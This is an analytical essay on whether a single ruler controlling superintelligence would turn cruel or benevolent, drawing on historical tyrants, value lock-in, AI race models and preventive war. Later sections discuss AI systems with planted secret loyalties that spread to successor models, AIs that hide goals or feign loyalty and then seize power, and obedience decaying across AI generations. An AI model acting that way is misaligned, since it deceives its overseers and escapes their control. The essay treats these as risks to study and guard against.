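Herd argues that famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice. Estimates for China's famine under Mao in 1959–1961 run from about 15 million deaths to 45 million or more. Frank Dikötter, whose *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) gives one of the highest totals, attributes around 2.5 million of those deaths to beatings, torture and summary killing. Dikötter's figures for China roughly fit Herd's ratio.

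However, the division between incompetence and intent obscures the decisions leaders made during the famines. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies behind the famine. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts, and the starvation got worse. Mao probably saw Peng as a rival, so insecurity played a part, but he had still heard an honest warning and punished the man who gave it. In the Soviet famine of 1932–1933, Stalin's government barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban to look for food. Historians disagree about whether he meant to kill them, but he could hardly have thought they would be better off staying.

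The Holocaust is the clearest exception to Herd's claim that, in every historical example he has encountered, people inflicted suffering mainly for pragmatic reasons. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, including workers whom their war economy needed. The killers believed Jews were a mortal threat, but that threat existed only in their ideology, so making Hitler safer from his real enemies would have given him no reason to stop.

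Leopold II's rule of the Congo is evidence that greed can drive a ruler to abuse people, and evidence against the idea that security is enough to prevent it. He never visited the Congo, and its people could not threaten his life or his throne in Belgium. Yet his agents took hostages, killed and mutilated people to make villagers collect rubber. The colony nearly ruined him financially in its early years, so financial pressure may explain how the system began. But the abuses continued after rubber had made him very rich by the late 1890s, while he spent the profits on grand buildings in Belgium. He gave up the colony only in 1908, when an international campaign forced him to.

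A superintelligence could have made the rubber for him, but it wouldn't have given him any concern for the people in the villages.

### Slaveholders and prison guards

Slaveholders had nearly absolute power over particular people, often for life. Some of their conduct supports the insecurity hypothesis, since masters who feared rebellion became more oppressive. After Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831, for example, Southern legislatures tightened the laws against enslaved people gathering and learning to read.

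Fear and profit don't explain everything slaveholders did. Thomas Thistlewood, an English overseer and later landowner in eighteenth-century Jamaica, kept a diary in which he recorded thousands of sexual acts with enslaved women, who were in no position to refuse, and deliberately disgusting punishments. He lived among a large enslaved majority and had reason to fear an uprising, so some of the punishments may have been meant to terrorise people into obedience. But the sexual exploitation made him neither safer nor richer. The corruption hypothesis predicts this sort of abuse, which would have been easier for him if he had been more secure.

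Thistlewood's case can't show whether power changed him or only gave him opportunities, because nobody knows what he would have done without it. The distinction matters for a forecast. If power mostly reveals what people already want, choosing the ruler carefully might help a great deal, but if power changes people, even a well-chosen ruler could go bad.

Prisons seem to offer a way to tell these possibilities apart, because ordinary people become guards. In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners until the researchers stopped the study early. The organisers had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners, as archival research by Thibault Le Texier later showed, but for decades people treated the study as proof that power corrupts. In a prison study that British psychologists ran with the BBC some thirty years after the Stanford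 experiment, the guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

Fast and colleagues propose another explanation for the guards' behavior in the Stanford prison experiment and for American soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Both groups had power over people who didn't respect them. This explanation fits their experiment but remains speculation, since nobody varied the guards' status in either prison. Abu Ghraib is also compatible with the insecurity hypothesis, because the soldiers were working in a war zone. But their prisoners were naked and under guard, and much of the humiliation had no obvious connection to anyone's safety.

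### Three dangers that never disappeared together

Each of these people lacked some part of the security Herd has in mind. Leopold had nothing to fear from the Congolese, but he grew old and wanted money. Stalin had beaten his rivals, but he expected a war and had taught everyone around him to lie. The law protected slaveholders, but they lived among people who had good reason to kill them. No ruler has been safe from death, rivals and false advice all at once, so no past case can show what a person becomes under those conditions.

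Herd can therefore explain away any cruel ruler by pointing to the danger that remained, which means the historical evidence can neither refute nor support the insecurity hypothesis. A testable version would be that each reduction in danger makes rulers somewhat better. The historical evidence for that version is mixed, since Franco and Leopold point in opposite directions, and the secure leaders in the Swiss experiments don't support it.

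Alternatively, rulers may improve only once all three dangers have gone, because a person who still has one serious thing to fear may go on behaving as though he had many. But death and rivals have also restrained bad rulers. A superintelligence would remove these restraints along with the fears, and nobody has yet seen which change matters more.

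## Whether a ruler's values would improve or be fixed

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger published some of the most optimistic estimates of what people would do with a superintelligence. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is better known for its pessimism about AI. Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven categories, and Soares estimated the probability of each in several scenarios. In the scenario where humans had a superintelligence to help them, he gave the best category nearly all the probability and the worst less than 0.5%. He called his numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff.

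He was less hopeful about humans who somehow never build superintelligence. His odds for the first six bins in that scenario were 1:5:7:5:14:1, with almost nothing on the seventh. They add up to 33, so dividing each by 33 gives the first column of percentages:

| Outcome | What it means | Unassisted humans | Unassisted humans who keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 3% | 14% |
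| Weak Utopia | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
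| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

Bad outcomes are likely in the first column mainly because of aliens. Soares thought that humans without superintelligence would have a 50% chance of losing the universe to an alien species and a 30% chance of losing it to an AI that aliens had built and failed to control. The last column covers the remaining 20%, in which neither happens. His odds there were 10:50:2:5:5:1, so he gave humans about an 82% chance of some kind of utopia in that case.

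Soares gave very low odds to futures worse than an empty universe. But he sorted futures into bins by their total value, so a future with astronomical suffering and even more happiness could fall in "Conscious Meh" or higher, although it counts as very bad in this report.

### The conditions behind the optimism

The scenario with a superintelligence assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming it at "the things we'd ideally want". One commenter objected that this amounts to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Another cut the odds of a good outcome roughly in half because they thought people might build a well-aligned AI and then deploy it unwisely.

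When one person gives the orders, the AI aims at whatever he wants, and people disagree about whether that matches what "we'd ideally want". A reader could accept Soares's figure completely and still think that a typical ruler has a one-in-five chance of ordering the AI to aim at what we'd ideally want. The figure would then support a 20% chance of a near-best future and would not apply to the other 80%.

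Soares expects unassisted humans to do well if "pilgrims" can always leave a society that is collapsing under its own bureaucracy and try something new elsewhere. Without that freedom, he sees "a big chance of falling into a dark attractor and staying there". A singleton could stop anyone from leaving, so a world under one controller might lack both a well-aimed AI and the freedom to leave.

Herd's estimate of 90–99% for good outcomes under a single ruler therefore needs support that Soares's estimates don't provide. Herd has to show that one person, starting with ordinary values, would come to want something close to what everyone would ideally want.

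### One person's extrapolated wishes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the standard that Habryka applied to tyrants, is the best-known attempt to define what humanity would ideally want. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 for humanity as a whole. In his version, an AI would work out what people would want if they had also grown up further together, then act on the wishes that converge and not on those that conflict. Every living person would count equally at the start.

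Two parts of this definition don't apply when the AI extrapolates only one person's wishes. He has nobody to grow up "together" with, and his wishes don't have to agree with anyone else's. If he has a strange ambition, CEV for humanity would probably exclude it because few others share it, but CEV for him alone might carry it out across the galaxy.

One participant in the discussion of Soares's estimates predicted that an AI extrapolating his brain alone would reach the same answer as one extrapolating everybody's. He would want it to consult everyone else, and his selfish wishes would use so little of the universe that almost all of it would be left for others. This is a good argument about someone who already wants to consult everyone, but a ruler who thinks most people are fools or heretics might not want to. Knowing more wouldn't necessarily change his mind if his contempt came from his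 values rather than a factual mistake.

Other people doubt that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. One commenter suggested that ancient Greeks might still want to die gloriously in battle after thinking it over. Another suspected that anyone who expects all of history's peoples to agree has quietly designed the process to produce modern Western liberal values. An older objection is that the result could depend on accidents, such as the order in which someone hears the arguments or his mood at the time. A ruler who first hears the case for animal welfare on the day his dog dies may give it much more weight than he would have a year later, and then judge later arguments in light of it.

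In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka prefers a tyrant's considered values to a language model's, even though he allows that humans may diverge radically from one another as they reflect and change themselves. A tyrant's values could therefore be better than a language model's and still end up far from what everyone else would want.

CEV is also an idealized process, which a real ruler might not follow. Even if his extrapolated wishes were excellent, he would have to start reflecting, continue when he disliked the conclusions, and then act on them, and he could stop at any point.

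### How much a surviving civilisation might lose

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says these figures are illustrative but close to his own views. At exactly 80% and 10%, raising the value of a surviving future to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival, because 80% of 12.5 equals 100% of 10.

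Part of the reason, which he develops with Fin Moorhouse, is that a good future depends on getting many things right. If its value is the product of several factors, success in the others can't make up for failure in one. Suppose there are five factors: how many people exist, how well they live, how they treat digital minds, how they use distant galaxies, and how well they prevent suffering. A civilisation that scores 70% on each gets 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the possible value. If it scores 100% on four and 5% on the other, it gets 5%. A ruler with good sense about everything except digital minds could therefore lose nearly all the value, and if those minds suffered on a large enough scale, the outcome would be very bad.

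Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a near-best future to an expedition to an uninhabited island. If the island is large and close, the ship may run into it by luck. If it is small, the crew needs good navigation, or enough smaller boats that one of them finds it. They think the island is small. To navigate there, most people would have to discover the right moral view and want to act on it.

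There are several reasons to doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values. People agree about a lot today partly because they need the same things, such as food, health and a working economy, whatever they ultimately value. Once a superintelligence supplied all of these, people would have to decide what to pursue for its own sake, and they might agree much less. They would also start from different intuitions and stop reflecting at different points. Some would rather not reflect at all if they might lose their faith by doing so.

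Another argument applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, they may be strange and demanding, and people could learn them and not care. If there aren't, the best view for each person is whatever they would endorse after ideal reflection, and different people have little reason to endorse the same thing. MacAskill thinks his case holds either way, because someone who rejects objective morality can still worry that the future won't match what they would want after careful thought.

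Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a second route to a near-best future, in which only some people find the right moral view and trade with everyone else. Those who care about distant galaxies could get them from people who only want a good life near home, giving up little in return. But a single controller could take anything that others own, so they would have nothing to offer him. Moorhouse and MacAskill also see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. The chance of a near-best future then depends heavily on whether the controller's own reflection leads him to the right view.

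The chance that a single ruler would use vast resources well could be very small. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses the word "bodhisattvas" for highly motivated people who would use such resources well. If only one person in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, a randomly chosen ruler would have a 0.01% chance of being one. The piece also considers "rivals", who care about the same distant galaxies but want something incompatible. It argues that about 10,000 to a million powerholders would be best for reaching a near-best future, if any two of them differed about as much as two randomly chosen people.

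Herd expects far more agreement on his "libertarian utilitarianism", and he bases this expectation on innate human drives and logic, not on objective moral facts. He doubts that people could hold a grudge for centuries. But he accepts that the resources a ruler kept for himself "might be a moral tragedy compared to best outcomes", though he would still consider the outcome an enormous victory compared with failure.

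His forecast and MacAskill's can both be right, because everyone might live in comfort and be grateful for the ruler's generosity while much of the future's potential value is lost. Suppose the ruler keeps a third of the universe and wastes it, and value is proportional to resources. The rest can then be worth at most 67% of the best feasible future, which is "mostly-great" but not "near-best". If the people who receive the rest achieve only a tenth of its potential, the total falls below 7%.

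MacAskill's low estimate concerns missed potential, so we can infer little from it about the risk of a very bad outcome. But his argument is a reason to doubt Herd's hope that reflection will usually lead a decent ruler close to the best outcome.

### Whether the ruler ever starts

Some numbers show how much depends on the small daily chance that a ruler asks for help to become wiser. Suppose that each day there is a 0.1% chance that the ruler starts open reflection, meaning that he asks for the best arguments against his own views and is willing to act on them. The chance that he has started within ten years, or about 3,650 days, is:

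1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

Nobody has measured this daily chance, and 0.1% is only an example.

The chance might also fall over time. cousin_it's flattered ruler, who gradually stops taking other people seriously, would become less likely to ask whether he was wrong. Suppose the daily chance starts at 0.1% and falls steadily, halving every year. Adding up all the daily chances, forever, gives:

0.001 × 365 / ln 2 ≈ 0.53

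The chance that he ever starts to reflect is then 1 − e^(−0.53), or about 41%. It reaches 37% in the first three years, and all later years add only about four percentage points, so an immortal ruler isn't much more likely to reflect than one who dies after a decade.

The average daily chance among rulers who haven't yet asked can fall even if no ruler ever changes. Suppose half of all possible rulers are curious, with a constant 0.1% chance of asking each day, and the other half would never ask. After ten years, nearly all the curious rulers, about 49% of the total, will have asked, so a ruler who still hasn't is about 97% likely to be one who never will.

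Both calculations also assume that nothing else closes the question first. Suppose that on any day the ruler might lock in his present values, so that no later change of mind could affect the future. Lock-in then takes the place of the mind-changing request in the commenter's objection to Herd. With constant daily chances of ε for reflection and λ for lock-in, reflection comes first with a probability of about ε/(ε + λ), so the ratio between them decides the race. If ε is 0.1%, the results are:

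| Daily chance of lock-in | Reflection comes first if ε stays at 0.1% | Reflection comes first if ε halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100%, eventually | 41% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 28% |
| 1% | 9% | 8% |

cousin_it's worry matters a great deal when lock-in is unlikely, but little when it is likely to happen quickly, because the first few months then decide whether the ruler reflects before lock-in. At a daily lock-in chance of 0.01%, a ruler who stays curious will probably reflect first, and one who loses interest probably won't. Herd could therefore be right that secure rulers rarely bind themselves but wrong that they usually improve.

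The future wouldn't always be terrible if a ruler fixed his values before they improved. A ruler of ordinary goodwill who fixed his first ideas would more likely leave people comfortable but waste most of what was possible. Giving a sadist more time to reflect may make little difference. Herd accepts that some people could think carefully, reach a stable set of values and still prefer that others suffer. Reflection would do most to prevent a very bad outcome when a kind ruler has made a terrible mistake that only new arguments could lead him to notice, such as overlooking the suffering of AI systems.

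### How a ruler could fix his values

Rulers have long tried to bind the future with constitutions, oaths and religious law, and later generations have reinterpreted or ignored them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make much stronger commitments possible. They think an institution run by AGI systems could preserve a detailed set of values and competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

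The ruler would first need a good record of what he values. A written text is a poor one, because words change meaning and no author foresees every case. If he wrote that nobody may suffer, his successors would have to decide whether a digital mind counts as somebody. A mind would be a much better record. The ruler could store an AI that shared his values or, if the technology existed, a detailed computer copy of his own brain. When a new kind of case came up, his machines could run the copy, explain the facts and ask it what to do.

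The record also has to survive. Parchment and human memory decay, but a computer can store information as digits and repair it. Suppose it keeps three copies of each digit and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between repairs, the chance that at least two of the three go wrong is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in 10¹⁷. Each extra pair of copies needs only a little more storage and makes failure far less likely. Keeping the copies at distant sites protects them against fires, earthquakes and asteroids.

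A perfect record doesn't help if whoever acts on it gradually changes. Human institutions change as their members learn, age and are replaced by younger people. An AI that learned from its work could change too, but its operators could restart it from the original version, which no one can do with a judge or a general. They could also have a fresh copy review the decisions of a copy that had worked for years, and replace the older one if the two disagreed about anything important.

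Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to resist outside threats. A singleton wouldn't need anyone's agreement and would have no rivals on Earth, so the main remaining dangers would be natural disasters too large for its defences and perhaps aliens.

The AI could still preserve the wrong values. If the original version misunderstood the ruler, every restart would restore the same misunderstanding, and every copy would vote for it. Error correction only helps when the copies go wrong independently. A ruler who wanted to be kind but left a mistake in the specification could make that mistake as permanent as the rest of it.

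A ruler's values could also become locked in without him ever deciding that they should govern the universe forever. MacAskill calls one such process "lock-in escape velocity", in which temporary power gives its holder time to make it last longer. A ruler with ten secure years might use them to extend his life by fifty, and use those fifty to design loyal successors.

### Why a secure ruler might still bind himself

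Herd replies that a ruler whose power is already secure has little reason to bind himself, because a commitment would only take away options. Promises are useful to people who need others to trust them, and this ruler does not. If he wants the same thing next year, he can order it then. This is a strong reply to the idea that a ruler would lock in his values out of habit or merely because he could.

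The argument is less convincing for a ruler who distrusts his future self. In a discussion under *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, a commenter said he would probably set up a safeguard against his future self. He didn't want to micromanage that self, but if the future became a universe of paperclips or torture chambers, he would want his mind reset to its present state so he could try to work out what had gone wrong.

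He recognized that a safeguard against going mad could also block moral improvement. If he had been an ancient Roman, he would have wanted to keep the option of abolishing slavery, however weird that felt at first. He found it hard to say which changes a person should accept and which should count as a disaster. A Roman who couldn't imagine a decent society without slaves might have set the same safeguard, and it would have reset him whenever he was about to become an abolitionist.

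A devout ruler would have an even stronger reason to lock in his beliefs. Herd treats the ability to change one's mind as a freedom that people want to keep, but someone who believes that doubt leads to damnation may see it as a danger. He could ask his AI for an honest forecast of how a century of open reflection would affect his faith. If the AI predicted that he would probably lose his faith, he might lock in his beliefs immediately. In that case, the honest adviser that Herd relies on would make lock-in more likely.

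Herd concedes in a footnote that some factors point towards "loose lock-in in the short term". Leaders gather flatterers around them, and an objective AI would only partly offset the flatterers' influence. People also tend to double down on bad decisions. Herd hopes that wiser advice might counteract this, but he says that how an absolute ruler would develop over centuries is "genuinely hard to predict".

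Even a loose lock-in could last a long time if the ruler kept renewing it. Herd's account of the long term also requires the chance of a strong lock-in to be extremely small. For a ruler to have a 90% chance of reflecting for a century without fixing his values, the average daily chance of lock-in could be no more than about one in 350,000. One bad week after a betrayal or a religious experience could account for most of the 10% risk allowed over the century. A rule that delayed any irreversible order for a year, and required the ruler to repeat it several times, would help a great deal. But he would have to adopt the rule himself, and perhaps early, since he might make hasty commitments even before his control was secure.

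Herd's point about freedom also applies only to the ruler's own mind. Fixing everyone else's values wouldn't reduce his options. He could ban new religions, decide what every school teaches, or have the AI design future generations to admire the customs he grew up with, and still be free to reverse all of it.

That would weaken one of the main ways Herd expects the ruler to improve. In Herd's more hopeful scenario, a whole civilisation grows in knowledge and moral understanding, and the results reach the ruler indirectly, mostly through his AI. Herd thinks basically good people would probably allow free speech and thought. But a ruler can do a lot of damage before it feels to him like thought control. Parents choose schools and governments approve textbooks, and few of them see this as tyranny. After a few generations under one approved curriculum, the ruler's subjects might have no serious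 criticism to offer him. The AI could still work out the arguments they would have made, but he would have to ask for them.

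## What could go wrong before control is secure

Every estimate of S, the chance of a very bad settled period, assumes that a ruler has reached a position from which nobody can remove him. T is the chance of a catastrophe before anyone reaches that position. Herd thinks security would improve a ruler, but no contender is secure at this stage. The contenders have armed rivals, little time, and an AI whose loyalty nobody has tested at full strength.

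### What a race does to caution

The danger starts before anyone has a superintelligence, because a team that skips careful safety work can finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

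A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The calculation is short when nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams have the same safety level and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

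s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Extra teams and extra enmity make disaster likelier. A higher μ makes it less likely, because capability then matters more and skimping on safety buys a smaller advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability or everybody's. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

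| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows what μ is for superintelligence. But in the model, information can, surprisingly, raise the risk. Two mildly hostile teams take full precautions when they know nothing about either team's progress, but run a 42% risk once each can see how close the other is. The leader can then be careful without losing the race only if it is well ahead.

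The prospect of a singleton increases the enmity between teams. A government that loses this race may lose everything permanently, whereas a company that loses an ordinary race can try again with its next product. The government's enmity, e, will therefore probably be close to 1. It would be lower among rivals who believed that the winner would be generous. The model caps e at 1, but Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, which would put e above 1. The commenter who would rather be turned into paperclips than ruled by today's elite is an example.

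People can behave this way without being reckless by temperament. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk alone don't explain the unsafe choices, because early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed. Each player bore only the risk they had created, whereas in a real race a cautious developer could die from another's recklessness, so its own caution protects it less.

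Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. The article cites a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious project might decide the outcome for everyone. But only a handful of organisations can afford to compete at the front, so the number of serious competitors is far smaller than 72.

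Some people accept these risks and still want their country to race. They argue that racing is better whatever the rival does, because it avoids losing to a rival that races and wins against one that holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game-theory model to catastrophic risks that accumulate as development continues, and suggests that such risks could create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation would depend on both sides believing in the risk, and a government that thinks its engineers have solved alignment has less reason to cooperate.

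### Sabotage and preventive war

A state that expects a rival to win for good has a reason to stop it first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because the state could either lose control of its AI and endanger everybody or keep control and be able to dominate everybody else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from covert damage to training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

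If the threat works, nobody bids for control and no single controller emerges. The danger is that someone bids anyway, or that a state is attacked when it wasn't making a bid.

Nuclear deterrence has worked because the victim of a first strike could still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of trying. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

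(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 12 when the chance of success, π, is 90%, and 910 when it is 10%. Secure weapons make π tiny, which raises the required prize so much that each side can safely wait. In the paper's version of the AGI race, waiting protects no one, because the loser can't retaliate against a winner with a loyal AI and shares the ruin if the winner's AI turns out to be disloyal.

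That result depends on the assumption that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power outright. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They think a country could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep a credible deterrent, or steal the winning model. They also describe China as only about six months behind the United States, and a gap of that size might never become decisive.

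Their main objection to MAIM is that nobody would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state might tolerate each small advance and never act. Developers could hide data centres or spread training over many sites. Sabotage might fail, and it might start a war, since American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

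Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM is a plan for acting before a rival succeeds, so it doesn't need a secure second strike or proof of who did what. Their proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without human researchers. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line can be useful without being precise, because no rival seems eager to test how large a cyberattack would provoke the United States.

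They are right about retaliation, but acting early makes the visibility problem worse. To prevent an attack, instead of only having to recognise one, a state has to judge how far a secret project has got and what it will be able to do next month. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a related assumption, that outsiders can detect and halt progress at some level before anyone builds a system smarter than humans.

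Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, thinks the threats themselves would be dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out and defends its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience over trying to win the race or slow it. Hendrycks and Khoja consider hardening provocative, because a rival may take it as preparation for a bid.

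Mazarr's case depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, leaving no single moment when one side could impose its rule. If he is right, preventive war and the prospect of a singleton are both less tempting. His proposal offers much less reassurance if one project is about to win.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. Herd expects an attack of the more likely kind, in which the leader uses its AGI's advice to sabotage other projects. On his account, this is how a single ruler comes about.

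A leading government could try to calm its rivals by promising not to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why the rivals might not believe it. An aggressive government would gain so much from decisive power that behaving well until it had that power would be worthwhile, so present good behaviour proves little. A sincere government could also change, because officials leave and those who stay may want more as domination becomes possible. Whether Acton or Herd is right about power therefore makes little difference at this stage. If Beijing suspects that Acton is right about Washington, it has a reason to attack even if Washington would have been generous.

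Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases. A rival that is unsure whether decisive power is possible, or whether the leader will get it, needs much less reassurance to keep it from going to war.

### Seizing power from inside

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could take power from the government, army and people of the country that wins the race, including in an established democracy. AI could make this possible by replacing the accomplices that coups have always needed.

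One risk factor is an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution. Forethought imagines officials buying robot soldiers as tension rises with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which takes priority when they conflict. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

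AI systems might also have secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AIs could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal to him too, and eventually one of them might be running a country's weapons. The country's president could believe he controlled the superintelligence when it was loyal to the executive. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

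The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials could have millions of copies working for them on weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy, while everybody else relied on weaker models. They might not need control of a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

A coup could be quick and almost bloodless, in which case it would add little to T and do its damage through S, by determining who rules. Anyone who planted a hidden loyalty in his country's army would have had to deceive his colleagues and the inspectors, perhaps for years. Few people of ordinary goodwill would do that, though some might if they believed that a worse contender was about to win. A small group would be safer than a single ruler, but there is little reason to expect a coup to leave a group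 in power, because its leader could replace his closest allies with AIs once he no longer needed them.

Forethought recommends rules that make AI systems follow the law and refuse to install secret loyalties, along with independent audits and security that works even against senior executives. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It thinks such measures could make the risk very low if work on them begins at once, but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power.

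These safeguards limit intent alignment, because an AI that refuses illegal orders doesn't do everything its controller wants. Its developers have to accept that it may refuse them too. Herd favors obedience because people can correct an obedient system, but every exception that stops a plotter might also hinder an honest engineer trying to correct it.

### When the AI outgrows its training

Coup plotters might use an AI that only pretended to be loyal. Forethought thinks their coup could succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. An elected government in charge of the same AI would be no safer.

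Hendrycks and Khoja consider a recursion one of the most likely ways to lose control, because AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors and people would supervise very little of it. If each new generation has a 99% chance of remaining as obedient as the one before, the chance that obedience survives ten generations is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and for fifty generations it is about 61%. The 99% figure is invented, and it might rise if obedient systems became better at checking their successors. But if a generation stopped being obedient, it would still be responsible for checking the next one.

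Tests on weaker systems can't establish whether an AI is loyal, since a disloyal one might behave well until it could take over. The decisive test comes when the AI is strong enough to resist correction, and if control fails then, the controller may not get another chance. Asking the AI whether it is loyal doesn't help, because a loyal system and a disloyal one would give the same answer.

A race leaves less time for checking. If the lead is six months, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, six months of extra testing would use all of it. A controller in that position would have to weigh a danger he couldn't measure against a defeat that was easy to imagine.

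### Orders given in a hurry

A new ruler would have to make some of his most important decisions when he had the least time to think. If a rival might strike next week, he could hardly delay every irreversible order for a year.

Some strategies for surviving the transition work only because they are hard to reverse. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. If the threat fails to deter an attack, the leader must either carry out a disastrous retaliation or reveal that the threat was a bluff. A leader who had handed the decision to an obedient AI to make the threat believable would not have that choice.

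Peaceful commitments can also be hasty. Patell and Guest propose "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it extremely difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its adversaries after gaining decisive power. A strong enough guarantee might lower T by preventing a nuclear war. It might also raise S, because the ruler could give away the means to help people living under a brutal government and so leave them under it permanently. He couldn't reverse the guarantee, even if he changed his mind after a century of moral reflection.

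People might also make commitments without realizing it. In the first weeks, someone has to decide who may give the system orders, what it should do if its controller dies, and whether its copies are beings whose suffering matters. Engineers might copy these answers into every later system because nobody had time to reconsider them.

### Time and the two kinds of risk

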